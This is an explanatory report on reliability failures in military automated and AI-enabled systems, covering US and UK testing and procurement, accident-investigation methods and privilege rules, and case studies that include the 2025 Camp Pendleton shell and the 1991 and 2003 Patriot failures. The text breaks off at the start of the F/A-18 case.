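# Reliability failures in military AI: what accident reports, tests and audits show, and how defence buyers use them

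## What a reliability failure is, and how a military system reaches service

Armed forces rely on software to detect aircraft in radar returns, sort imagery, fly drones and count spare parts. Some of this software follows rules that engineers wrote, and the rest relies at least partly on models trained on examples. Both kinds fail, and people outside the military learn how mostly from incident breakdowns, which are published accounts that reconstruct a failure step by step and name its causes. The most detailed of these concern air-defence systems that contained no machine learning.

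In this report, an automated system carries out set functions by fixed rules once someone switches it on, as an air-defence battery does in automatic mode. In an AI-enabled system, at least one function depends on a model learned from data. Official usage is looser. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the UK Ministry of Defence's directive on AI, counts expert systems as AI, though these typically run on rules written by hand. A system that a government calls "AI" may therefore not use a learned model.

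The United States Department of Defense (DOD), which the present administration calls the Department of War, had reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026, according to officials from its Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which leads AI adoption across the department. They gave the figure to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress and published it in *Artificial Intelligence*. A use case is a specific scenario in which the department employs AI. One example is Maven, a project dating from 2017, whose software detects and identifies objects in imagery and video and points analysts to unusual activity.

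The figure of 378 counts purposes. It doesn't include how many copies of each system exist or how often they are used, so it doesn't show exposure, which is the number of hours, sorties or decisions in which a failure could have occurred. Ten known failures in a hundred hours is a much worse record than ten in a million hours, but nobody can turn a count of failures into a rate without knowing the exposure.

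### What counts as a failure

A reliability failure occurs when a system does not do what its users were entitled to expect under the conditions in which they use it, whether or not harm follows. For example, an air-defence battery that classifies an airliner as a missile has failed even if nobody fires.

Much of the argument in a real case is over what "entitled" means. The UK Ministry of Defence ties reliability to a system's operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for. Nobody can expect AI to be reliable outside that domain. Inside it, the ministry asks for performance within stated limits rather than freedom from error, which nobody can guarantee.

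A hypothetical drone detector has a camera on a mast and a learned model that picks out small drones and sounds an alarm for a soldier at a screen. If its makers promised that it would catch 95 in 100 drones in daylight, it can miss one at noon without breaking that promise, but it can't miss 40 in 100. A miss at night is a failure if nobody told the soldiers that the promise covered only daylight. Even a detailed account of a single miss may not show whether the detector fell short of its standard or made an error the standard allows.

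The fault behind a failure can arise in five places, and the drone detector can illustrate each of them:

- Data: every training image came from a summer exercise, and the model misses drones against snow.
- Model or software: an error in the tracking code rounds off the time, and the alarm points to the wrong patch of sky.
- Interface: the screen marks a near-certain detection and a doubtful one with the same red square.
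- Operator: a soldier sees a gull through binoculars and still reports a drone, because the alarm sounded.
- Organisation: the unit has one soldier watching six screens through a twelve-hour night.

The soldier with the binoculars shows automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. The opposite error is to distrust a correct output, as when someone who has sat through two hundred false alarms ignores a true one. In both cases, the user's trust doesn't match the system's performance. The UK Ministry of Defence wants training to include edge cases so that users learn where a system is weak. The five places also overlap in practice, so an investigator who looks only at the operator will write "human error" about an event to which the red square and the duty roster also contributed.

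Air-defence crews also use identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio exchange in which a ground station or ship sends a coded query and a transponder on the aircraft sends back a coded reply. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly. The lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly transponder may be broken, switched off or set to the wrong code, and airliners do not carry the secret military codes.

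### Fixed rules and learned models

An automated battery might treat a track as a missile if it flies faster than a set speed, descends more steeply than a set angle and gives no IFF reply. This rule may be a bad one, since a friendly jet in a steep dive with a dead transponder also fits it. But a tester can read the rule, work out which combinations matter and try values on either side of each limit, and after an accident an investigator can find the line that produced the result. Large rule-based systems become too intricate for anyone to test in full, so they differ from learned models partly in degree.

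The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, explains that programmers code the decision logic of a conventional system by hand, whereas an AI-enabled system derives its logic from patterns in training data. A tester therefore cannot read a learned model's logic the way they could read a conventional program's code. A tester also cannot list every possible input. A single greyscale frame of 640 by 480 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, can take 256^307,200 different values, a number with about 740,000 digits.

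Testers therefore sample, and a sample supports only a statistical claim. If the detector completes 300 independent trials without a miss, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its true miss rate is below about 1 per cent (a rule of thumb puts the upper limit at three divided by the number of trials). This claim applies only to conditions like those of the trials.

The condition often fails because of distribution shift, a difference between the data on which developers trained or tested a model and the data it receives in use. Suppose the detector finds 95 per cent of drones against open sky and 60 per cent against trees. A test set in which nine drones out of ten appear against sky yields a score of 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5 per cent. If the mast is moved to a wooded valley, where seven out of ten appear against trees, the same model's score drops to 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 60 = 70.5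 per cent.

Under the American manual, testers must hold an independent test dataset that the developers never see, with examples that resemble the training data and examples that don't. The dataset covers only the differences from the training data that someone anticipated, so it will include snow, for example, only if a tester expects the system to be used somewhere cold.

Learned models also tend to change after approval, because developers retrain them on new data. Retraining can unintentionally change how a model handles other inputs. The Department of Defense also tells testers to allow for the same training data producing different models on different runs. A test result therefore applies only to the version tested. If an account of an incident omits the version, readers cannot match the failure to the test record.

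Engineers meet the same difficulty when they write requirements. In ordinary software, they trace each system requirement down to detailed software requirements, then to code and tests, and back up again. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that with machine learning this trace often breaks at the detailed level. The drone detector, for example, has no line of code for "ignore gulls". The ministry's remedy is to make developers show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the higher requirement, so a description of the training data becomes part of what the buyer orders.

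### From requirement to fielding in the United States

*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, divides a typical military purchase into six phases. Officials assess an operational need, turn it into technical requirements, look for suppliers, select one, manage the contract and delivery, and review the outcome. For AI, these phases often run at the same time and repeat. The AI usually comes as a component of a larger platform or as an upgrade to one already in service, so a unit can acquire a learned model even if no one set out to buy an AI system.

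Suppose the US Army wants the drone detector. It states the requirement and chooses an acquisition pathway, which determines the reviews and documents the programme needs. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) describes four pathways that matter for testing weapons: one for urgent needs, a "middle tier", one for major capabilities and one for software. A programme manager, the official who runs the purchase, then negotiates the contract. The test organisations need a say in it, because unless the contract gives them access to the training data and the model, they will later have to take the company's performance figures on trust.

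Developmental testing comes next. The developer and the programme office test whether a design meets its specification, for example whether the model finds 95 per cent of the drones in recorded footage, or whether the mast stands up to wind. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees this testing, and the Under Secretary's staff issued the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). Since August 2025, according to GAO, the CDAO has been under the same Under Secretary, so one official is now responsible for both the spread of AI through the department and oversight of its developmental testing.

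Operational testing checks whether a system works for its mission when ordinary military users operate it in realistic conditions. For the drone detector, tired soldiers would watch the screen in rain, with gulls and friendly drones nearby. Each service's own test organisations run these trials, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), DOD's independent test office, oversees them. By law, DOT&E approves the operational test plans of major defence programmes. It also monitors live-fire testing, which measures how lethal a system is and how well it survives attack. A purchase as small as the drone detector might never come before DOT&E. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 45 in January 2026.

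DOT&E reports what the tests found, but the milestone decision authority, a senior acquisition official in the department or the service, decides whether to buy and may go ahead despite known defects. Traditionally the operational test uses equipment from a small first production run, and its results inform the decision to produce at full rate. The evidence for acceptance may be set out in an assurance case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use, so an assurance case for guarding an airfield does not cover guarding a moving convoy. Once accepted, the system is fielded, meaning that it is handed over to units for real use.

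The Department of Defense gives the programme manager the main responsibility for what happens afterwards. The manager must plan for maintaining the model and define in advance the criteria that will trigger new operational testing. Testers must make it possible to detect drift in the incoming data promptly, and must support ways of returning to an earlier version if the new one doesn't work properly. Each programme decides in its own plan how much retraining means the detector must be tested again.

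These written rules have a large gap, because the manual does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The department intends to add both once test procedures mature. Yet the use cases GAO examined included agentic AI, software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision and usually runs on a generative model. The rules are also about to change. DOT&E promised in its *2025 Annual Report* to re-examine and overhaul test policy and manuals. Congress has also ordered a separate DOD team to write department-wide standards for model performance and testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

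### How the British path differs

Britain buys military equipment through a cycle called CADMID, after its stages: concept, assessment, demonstration, manufacture, in-service and disposal. Officials designed it for physical platforms, but software and AI still go through it, according to *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Since April 2026, a three-month fast lane has been open for software, AI and off-the-shelf products. Contracts worth more than £20 million had previously taken an average of 6.5 years to award.

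The two countries also differ over who judges the evidence. The United States has a test office with statutory powers, while the British directive leaves "risk owners", the people answerable for a system's risks, to decide whether the evidence is good enough. An ethical risk rating determines how senior the decision-maker must be. Moderate and minor cases stay within the ministry's main budget-holding organisations, major ones go to defence-wide bodies such as the Investment Approvals Committee, and critical ones go to the ministry's second permanent under-secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers. Each budget-holding organisation appoints a responsible AI senior officer, and when a system moves from developers to users, the receiving officer must understand and accept the risk. The UK Ministry of Defence calls much of this an "aiming point", with many of the supporting tools still in development,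 so the directive is poor evidence of what any particular programme did.

The Defence Safety Authority regulates safety across British defence, including flying through its Military Aviation Authority, and investigates accidents. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, a charter from the Defence Secretary grants it independence, and its director general may take unresolved safety concerns straight to the minister. Its investigators work on a no-blame basis, according to the Defence Safety Authority's *Defence Accident Investigation Branch (DAIB)*.

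Such an inquiry is a safety investigation, whose only purpose is to prevent a recurrence. Armed forces usually do not publish its witness statements and analysis, although Britain releases redacted reports of some inquiries. A separate command or legal investigation examines facts and responsibility, and its report is the one the public usually sees.

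## How military accident investigations work and what they publish

Suppose the drone detector from the previous section is guarding an airfield at night when a small drone crosses the fence and damages a parked helicopter. The soldier on watch remembers no warning. Investigators must work out what happened, why, and what should change.

Evidence disappears quickly, so the first people on the scene focus on preserving it. Under the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Investigations and Reports* (2021), an interim board collects the evidence and then hands over to a full safety investigation board. At the airfield, the interim board would photograph and collect the wreckage, copy the detector's logs and video before the machine overwrites them, and note which version of the model was running. It would also stop anyone from installing an update.

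The investigators then build a timeline, which usually means reconciling several clocks. If the fence camera's clock runs 40 seconds slow, an alarm that sounded 10 seconds before the drone crossed will seem to have sounded 30 seconds after it. They interview the soldier, the previous watch and the technicians, preferably before the witnesses compare memories.

Next, the investigators test explanations against the records. If the model missed the drone, the log will contain no detection. If the screen froze, the log will contain a detection but no sign that the display showed it. If the soldier dismissed the alarm, there will be a record of the keystroke. They can also replay the video through the same version of the model and send suspect hardware to a laboratory.

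An Air Force board identifies contributing factors first, then causes, then findings and recommendations. Commanders above the board review its work and may add endorsements, signed comments that accept, amend or reject its conclusions. Somebody then has to track each recommendation until an official closes it. In Britain, the Defence Accident Investigation Branch tracks recommendations from safety investigations. Closing a recommendation means that an official has accepted the response. Only further testing or use can show whether the response worked.

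### Why American forces investigate twice

American forces often run both a safety investigation and a legal investigation of one accident, because they want the same witnesses to help prevent another accident and settle responsibility. Under the Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011, amended 2019), only the legal investigators gather evidence for lawsuits, compensation claims, discipline and public release. Nobody may work on both investigations of the same accident. The safety investigators pass on physical evidence and plain facts, but not their reasoning. After any friendly-fire incident, the commander of US forces in the region must convene a legal investigation.

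The safety investigators' reasoning is protected by what is called privilege. The rationale is that a soldier is more likely to admit a mistake if the admission can't end his career. In aviation, friendly-fire and complex-system cases, safety investigators may promise a witness confidentiality, but they must do so explicitly and can't offer it routinely to every witness. The promise doesn't cover anything the witness tells the legal investigators, even if he repeats the same admission.

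Besides witness statements, privilege covers the safety investigators' notes, analysis, findings, causes and recommendations, as well as their superiors' endorsements. The department may generally release an animation made only from flight-recorder data, but not one that includes the investigators' interpretation. It may not use privileged material to discipline anyone or decide who is liable, and it refuses freedom-of-information requests for such material. In Congress, only the chair and the senior minority member of each armed services committee may see a privileged report, at a briefing they have personally requested. A contractor can see parts of a report after signing a non-disclosure agreement, but can't see confidential statements unless it is working directly for the investigation. A company that trained a faulty model might therefore learn the board's conclusion but not what the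 soldier told investigators about the screen display.

A federal court upheld these limits on use in *Machin v. Zuckert* in 1963, according to Kirtland Air Force Base, home of the Air Force Safety Center. The base also says the Air Force does publish the findings of accident investigation boards, which may work at the same time as a safety investigation.

A service's safety centre can release a privileged report after "sanitising" it, which means removing the date, the place, the equipment's identification number, all names and anything from a confidential statement. The remaining findings and recommendations then lose their privilege. Readers can learn from them, but can't easily match them to a test record or work out the conditions at the time of the accident. The department withholds a report altogether if the accident is so well known that the sequence of events alone would identify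 it. After 30 years, it may release a report's findings if this would harm neither national defence nor the privilege itself. The department could not release safety findings on the 2003 Patriot incidents under this rule before 2033.

The public therefore usually reads a report whose writers could not use the safety board's analysis. If the report contains little about software, that is weak evidence that nobody examined the software.

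### What Britain does differently

Britain publishes the safety inquiry itself. Service inquiries replaced boards of inquiry and several other types of military inquiry in 2008, as the Select Committee on Merits of Statutory Instruments' *Twenty-Fifth Report* explains. The Defence Safety Authority (2025) keeps a public collection of reports going back to 2011.

The law requires an inquiry after the death of anyone subject to service law if there may be something of consequence to learn. For safety cases, the Defence Safety Authority's director general normally convenes the panel. It has a president and at least two other members, all military personnel or Crown servants, whom the authority takes out of their own service's chain of command. Professional accident investigators advise them. Witnesses give evidence on oath, and under *The Armed Forces (Service Inquiries) Regulations 2008*, people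 whom the inquiry may affect are entitled to attend, under conditions the president sets. The authority can also hold a less formal "non-statutory" inquiry, which can't compel witnesses. It convened four inquiries of each type in 2023–24, according to its *DSA annual assurance report April 2023 to March 2024*.

A panel must not attribute blame or give an opinion on legal liability, but its witnesses have less protection than American ones. According to a public consultation by the Defence Safety Authority (2022), courts and disciplinary hearings can't admit a witness's evidence against that witness, except in a perjury case, but the police or the Health and Safety Executive can seize the evidence and use it to guide their own investigations. Civilian air accident investigators may not hand witness statements to the police unless the High Court orders it.

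The authority wanted similar protection for its own inquiries. It cited a 2016 judgment in which Mr Justice Singh refused to give the police a pilot's statements to civilian investigators and warned of a "chilling effect" on later witnesses. His warning is reasoning about how people would probably behave and doesn't measure how candid British military witnesses are now. The consultation document also acknowledged that coroners may need the same evidence to explain a death, and that making them apply to the High Court could cause delay and expense. After reviewing the responses, the Defence Safety Authority was still considering how to proceed, and the full government response was pending. None of the 56 clause titles listed in the Ministry of Defence's *Armed Forces Bill 2026* (2026) refers to service inquiries.

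British readers see the panel's reasoning and recommendations, which an American safety board would normally keep private, but some witnesses may be more guarded in their testimony.

### Four ways of explaining an accident

Investigators also need a way to decide what counts as a cause. The US Department of Defense requires the services to record human error under a common classification. The best-known scheme is the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed for the US Navy and Marine Corps. It has four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that made them more likely, supervision, and the influence of the wider organisation. An investigator typically starts with someone's act and works upwards, assigning codes at each level. A safety centre can then add up the codes from hundreds of accidents to find recurring factors such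 as fatigue, although the codes show little about how the factors interacted.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as failures of control. In her System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), people, organisations and software act as controllers, which issue instructions to parts of a system and receive feedback. Each controller acts on a model of the process it controls. If that model is wrong, an accident can happen even when every component meets its specification. Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) is the investigation method based on STAMP. Investigators map who controlled what, then ask what information each controller had and why its actions made sense at the time. CAST takes longer than coding, needs access to headquarters and contractors, and produces results that are harder to count across accidents.

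In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can foresee, and which have so little slack that a small fault spreads before anyone can stop it. He thought adding safety devices could make matters worse by adding complexity. He might recommend simplifying such a system or abandoning it. Critics reply that complexity and slack are hard to measure in advance, so the theory fits almost any accident afterwards. Researchers who studied US aircraft carriers also found crews running complex, fast-moving operations with few serious accidents.

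Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) examines a 1994 accident in which American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The case did not involve machine learning. Snook attributes the shootdown to "practical drift", in which units gradually replace written procedures with local habits that suit their daily work. The helicopter crews, for example, were using the wrong identification friend or foe (IFF) code for the area. Such habits can be harmless for years, until one group relies on another to follow the written procedure. But most organisations drift, usually without an accident, so finding drift after a disaster doesn't show that it was the decisive cause.

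### One failure, two recommendations

The method of investigation affects what an armed force does next. At the airfield, the log shows that the model detected the drone, the screen displayed a red square, and the soldier dismissed the alarm four seconds later. Standing orders required him to check every alarm through a thermal sight. The detector had raised 41 alarms that night, and the other 40 were gulls. At three minutes each, checking them all would have taken just over two hours. Crews had stopped checking weeks earlier, and their sergeant knew. False alarms had doubled since the model was updated the previous month, but the programme office didn't know because the unit had no way of reporting them.

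An HFACS investigator would probably code the dismissal as a routine violation, the twelve-hour watch as a condition that encouraged it, and the sergeant's tolerance as poor supervision. The investigator would likely recommend retraining the crews, enforcing the check and shortening the watch.

A CAST investigator would also ask why dismissing the alarm made sense to the soldier. The soldier assumed that gulls caused the night alarms, which was true of 40 out of 41. The programme office thought the update had not changed the false-alarm rate, and it received no feedback that could correct this. The recommendations would include a button for reporting false alarms, a night trial with gulls before each update, and a false-alarm limit that triggers retesting.

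Both investigators could accept every fact in the other's report. A thorough HFACS investigator could find the update when examining the organisational level, and a CAST investigator could object to the long watch. But when an inquiry begins with the soldier, investigators come to the update last and may run out of time or access before they get there. The HFACS recommendations mostly change the unit's routine, while the CAST recommendations change what the buyer must ask of the company.

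### Hindsight, missing comparisons and blame

Once investigators know that the 41st alarm was a drone, they find it hard to see the red square as the soldier saw it. Baruch Fischhoff tested this effect in his 1975 paper *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight*. In one experiment, students read a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Fischhoff didn't tell one group how the war ended, and he told each of four other groups that a different one of the outcomes had happened.

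Students who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8 per cent chance, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2 per cent. For a stalemate followed by a peace settlement, the figure rose from 12.3 to 27.0 per cent among students who believed it had happened. At least three of the four outcomes were false, so real knowledge of the war can't explain the pattern. In further experiments, people who knew an outcome also overestimated how likely they or others would have thought it without that knowledge.

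The participants were students judging short texts, and trained investigators with logs may do better. Hindsight mainly affects judgements about what someone should have foreseen, not evidence such as timestamps or wreckage. Investigators can partly correct for it by showing other crews the whole night's alarms in order, without revealing which one was real, and counting how many crews dismiss the real one.

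Studying only failures can also mislead investigators about causes. If nine out of ten missed drones occurred on a long watch, that would not implicate long watches if nine out of ten uneventful nights had them too. Near-miss reports help because they show what prevented harm. The Defence Safety Authority's *Notifying the Defence Accident Investigation Branch* defines a near miss as an incident that narrowly avoided death, serious injury or significant loss of capability. If another soldier had checked the 30th alarm on a different night and found a drone, the report would be evidence that the check was worth keeping. Yet people report near misses selectively, and some reporting is optional. Under January 2026 guidance in the Department of the Air Force's *DAFMAN 91-224* (2022), reporting is not mandatory for any Class E event, the least serious class. Near misses are also unusual, so investigators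 need records from ordinary nights as well. A single failure can still prove that a particular sequence of events is possible, which may be enough to justify a new test.

Accident counts are also hard to interpret without a measure of exposure, such as flying hours. The US Navy had 16 aviation accidents and 11 accidents afloat in the most serious class in fiscal 2026, the most in a decade (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy reports highest number of Class A aviation, afloat mishaps*). These counts alone can't show whether the fleet became less safe or just busier. For a learned model, the measure might be images processed or decisions made, which someone has to arrange to log before anything goes wrong.

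Investigators also face pressure to find a culprit. The operator is usually the last person who could have prevented the accident, and retraining one soldier costs less than redesigning a system. Investigators can also face pressure to spare a senior officer or a supplier. No-blame rules and independent conveners reduce these pressures. Personal responsibility sometimes matters, and separate legal or disciplinary proceedings deal with it.

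Dissenting endorsements are another check. When a senior commander rejects a finding in writing, readers can see which conclusion was disputed and compare the reasons on each side. The commander may also be protecting the command, so rank alone isn't a reason to accept the dissent. Privilege covers the endorsements of American safety reports, so the public can normally see such disagreement only in command or legal investigations, such as the one into USS Vincennes.

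### The shell over Interstate 5

On 18 October 2025, Marines fired artillery over a Californian motorway at Camp Pendleton to celebrate the Marine Corps' 250th anniversary. One shell exploded early, and fragments hit two California Highway Patrol vehicles without injuring anyone. The shell had an electronic fuze, but the case did not involve machine learning. The Marine Corps carried out a command investigation, and its *Command Investigation* (2026) lists endorsements dated from October 2025 to January 2026.

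The investigators concluded that the fuze had malfunctioned but could not establish why. They wrote that there "is no definitive answer", the Associated Press reported, and they found no negligence. The Spokesman-Review's *‘One in a million’ malfunction rained shrapnel onto Interstate 5* gives the fullest account of the explanations they considered. They ruled out a collision with a drone but thought a bird strike was possible, although nobody had seen a bird on the shell's path and the fragments carried no organic residue. Some of the guns stood only 10 to 15 feet apart, closer than several career artillery officers had seen before, though no rule set a minimum distance for this kind of firing. Stray electromagnetic energy might also have affected the fuze. The investigators asked the Secret Service about jamming equipment, and the White House Military Office replied that it had used none.

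Investigators suspected that firing the guns together at such close quarters might have caused interference, but had no way to test this, according to KPBS's *'One in a million' defect led to October I-5 artillery explosion*. Listing untested possibilities like this is more useful to engineers than confidently blaming a gun crew, because it identifies an experiment that nobody has yet run.

The investigators' statistics are less convincing. They called the malfunction a statistical anomaly because the manufacturing standard for the fuze allows one defect in a million. But they knew of an earlier malfunction in 2017, and whether two malfunctions fit the standard depends on how many of these fuzes the armed forces have fired. Two in 20,000 firings, for example, would be a hundred times the allowed rate. A manufacturing standard also doesn't show how the fuze behaves among tightly packed guns.

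The best comparison is the rehearsal the day before, when Marines fired 30 rounds over the motorway, according to Task & Purpose's *‘One-in-a-million’ malfunction caused Marine artillery round to explode*. The guns were already in their new positions, and the rehearsal went without trouble. But by the rule of thumb in the previous section, 30 rounds without a failure rule out only a failure rate above about 10 per cent.

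The press accounts also disagree on technical details. The Spokesman-Review put the guns in a box 50 metres square, Task & Purpose in one 165 yards square, and KPBS in a space about 35 metres long. Fifty metres is roughly 164 feet, so Task & Purpose may have written yards instead of feet. Anyone designing a test of the interference theory would need the original report to get the spacing right. KPBS also reported that the investigators had ruled out a bird strike, while The Spokesman-Review reported that they had left the possibility open.

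The California Highway Patrol's *CHP produces incident report after artillery round from Camp Pendleton prematurely detonated* describes a separate inquiry, which recommended reviewing how federal and local agencies had communicated before the firing. The agencies can act on that recommendation without knowing why the fuze failed.

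## The Patriot missile failures of 1991 and 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles. In 1991 and 2003 it ran on rules written by engineers and used no machine learning. Catalogues of AI failures can suggest otherwise. The AI Incident Database's *Patriot Missile System Misclassified US Navy Aircraft* attributes the loss of a Navy jet in 2003 to an "AI system deployed by US Navy", although Patriot belonged to the Army.

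A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control station where the crew sits. A battalion usually has six batteries and a control centre that coordinates them. In 1991, one battery failed to engage an incoming missile because of a software error that anyone can reproduce with a calculator. In 2003, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, and the published accounts still disagree about how this happened.

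### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, the attack also wounded 97 people, and no Patriot fired at the missile. The most detailed public account is GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992). GAO interviewed the officials who maintained the software, read the Army's analyses, and checked them against Patriot's code.

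When the radar picked up something that looked like a Scud, the computer predicted where the object would appear next. It then processed radar returns only from that area, called the range gate. If an object appeared inside the gate, the computer classified it as a Scud, and the battery could fire.

The prediction used the object's speed and the time of the last detection. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, so it stood at 36,000 after an hour. The computer had to convert this count into seconds, including fractions of a second, in registers only 24 bits long. A tenth has no exact binary form, just as a third has no exact decimal form, so the converted time was slightly too small. GAO's figures imply a loss of about 0.0000000954 seconds on each tick, which matches the error from cutting off the binary form of a tenth after 23 places.

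The clock ticks 3.6 million times in 100 hours, so an error of 0.0000000954 seconds per tick adds up to about 0.343 seconds. GAO calculated that this moved the range gate by 687 metres, which implies a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second. But the same report gives the Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,676 metres per second. At that speed, the gate would have moved by 576 metres.

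| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in GAO's table (metres) | Shift at 3,750 mph (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 46 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 115 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 276 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 576 |

The difference between the two speeds doesn't affect the conclusion. Army officials told GAO that Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 per cent. Israeli data showed a shift of 20 per cent after 8 hours, or 2.5 per cent an hour, so a battery would reach the limit after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, and at that rate its gate would have shifted by about 250 per cent.

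GAO's explanation doesn't cover why the clock error failed to cancel. A prediction depends on the interval between two clock readings, so if the computer had converted both in the same way, most of the error should have cancelled when it subtracted one from the other. The report doesn't identify where in the code the conversions differed, so an engineer could use it to calculate the size of the error but not to find every line that needed correcting. It also doesn't show that an interceptor would have hit the Scud if the battery had fired.

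### Two weeks of warning

The Army's Patriot project office in Alabama received the Israeli data on 11 February, two weeks before the strike. Its staff confirmed that Patriot lost accuracy over time, wrote a software correction and released it on 16 February. On 21 February, they told users that new software was on its way and warned that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but they didn't say how many hours that meant. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the strike, because the Army needed time to arrange air and ground transport in a war zone.

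The crew could have removed the error without new software by restarting Patriot, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. A warning to restart every few hours would have been enough, but officials had not used the Israeli data to work out when the system would stop tracking Scuds. They told GAO they had presumed nobody would run a battery for that long, so they saw no need for more detailed guidance.

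That presumption came from Patriot's original purpose. Its designers expected it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles, moving often to avoid detection and operating for only a few hours in each place. In Saudi Arabia, batteries stayed in one position to guard airfields and ports against missiles more than twice as fast as the targets Patriot was designed for. By September 1991, the project office had run an endurance test to look for other problems caused by long running times. GAO mentions no earlier test of this kind. Running the system for a day and then simulating a Scud attack would have revealed the fault, since the limit was about 20 hours.

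The Army also had little data of its own. Patriot had no built-in recorder, and American commanders refused to connect portable ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders used them and shared the data. Without that data, the project office might not have known about the drift before the strike.

Readers can rely heavily on a single published account of the 1991 Dhahran failure, because the fault was the same in every battery that ran the same software for the same time. Engineers could confirm it without knowing what the crew saw or did, whereas the 2003 accidents depended much more on such details.

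### The RAF Tornado

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States and four allies deployed about 60 Patriot batteries to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which independently advises the US Secretary of Defense, the batteries had no assigned role against aircraft but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

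Late on 22 March 2003, Greenwich time, an American Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. An RAF Board of Inquiry investigated in parallel with the US Army and had access to the flight recorder, the wreckage and American witness statements. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the board's findings.

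The Tornado was descending through about 18,000 feet when a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen marked it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

Patriot identified a missile by its flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much tighter, to fit the missiles Iraq was known to have.

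An IFF reply in Mode 4, an encrypted military code, would have prevented the engagement. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. The board thought a power failure was the most likely reason. Some such failures triggered no cockpit warning, so the crew would not have known to follow the procedures for an aircraft without IFF.

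Coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, but the Patriot battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board concluded that this made the accident more likely. However, loading the codes would have made no difference if the power failure had disabled every mode, and the published summary doesn't make clear whether it did.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. They also had no data link to show them the wider air picture. This isolation may explain why they never received the Mode 1 codes. The planners who wrote the return routes for aircraft had not taken the Patriots' positions into account.

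The board was more certain about some of the eight contributory factors than others. It stated without qualification that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. It found that Patriot would "probably" have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited, and that a better view of the airspace would have made the crew "more likely" to recognise the aircraft. But the crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system, and had practised on generic threats rather than on false alarms.

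US Central Command, which ran the war, gave the public a narrower explanation. It attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's IFF and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British junior defence minister, Ivor Caplin (2004), told Parliament on the same day that no single cause was to blame. The RAF board's findings point to changes in Patriot's software, training and communications as well as a better transponder, which is the only remedy a reader might infer from the American statement.

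Even the time available to the crew is uncertain. John Hawley, who was a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, puts it at less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), while the RAF board puts it at one minute. MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it. The two figures may measure different intervals, but neither source specifies exactly when its interval begins. A tester would need to know which figure is right, because a crew could telephone a neighbouring battery in a minute but could do little more in ten seconds than accept or reject what the screen shows.

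### The Navy F/A-18

On 2 April 2003, a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, as he returned to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the investigation summary that Central Command released more than 20 months later.

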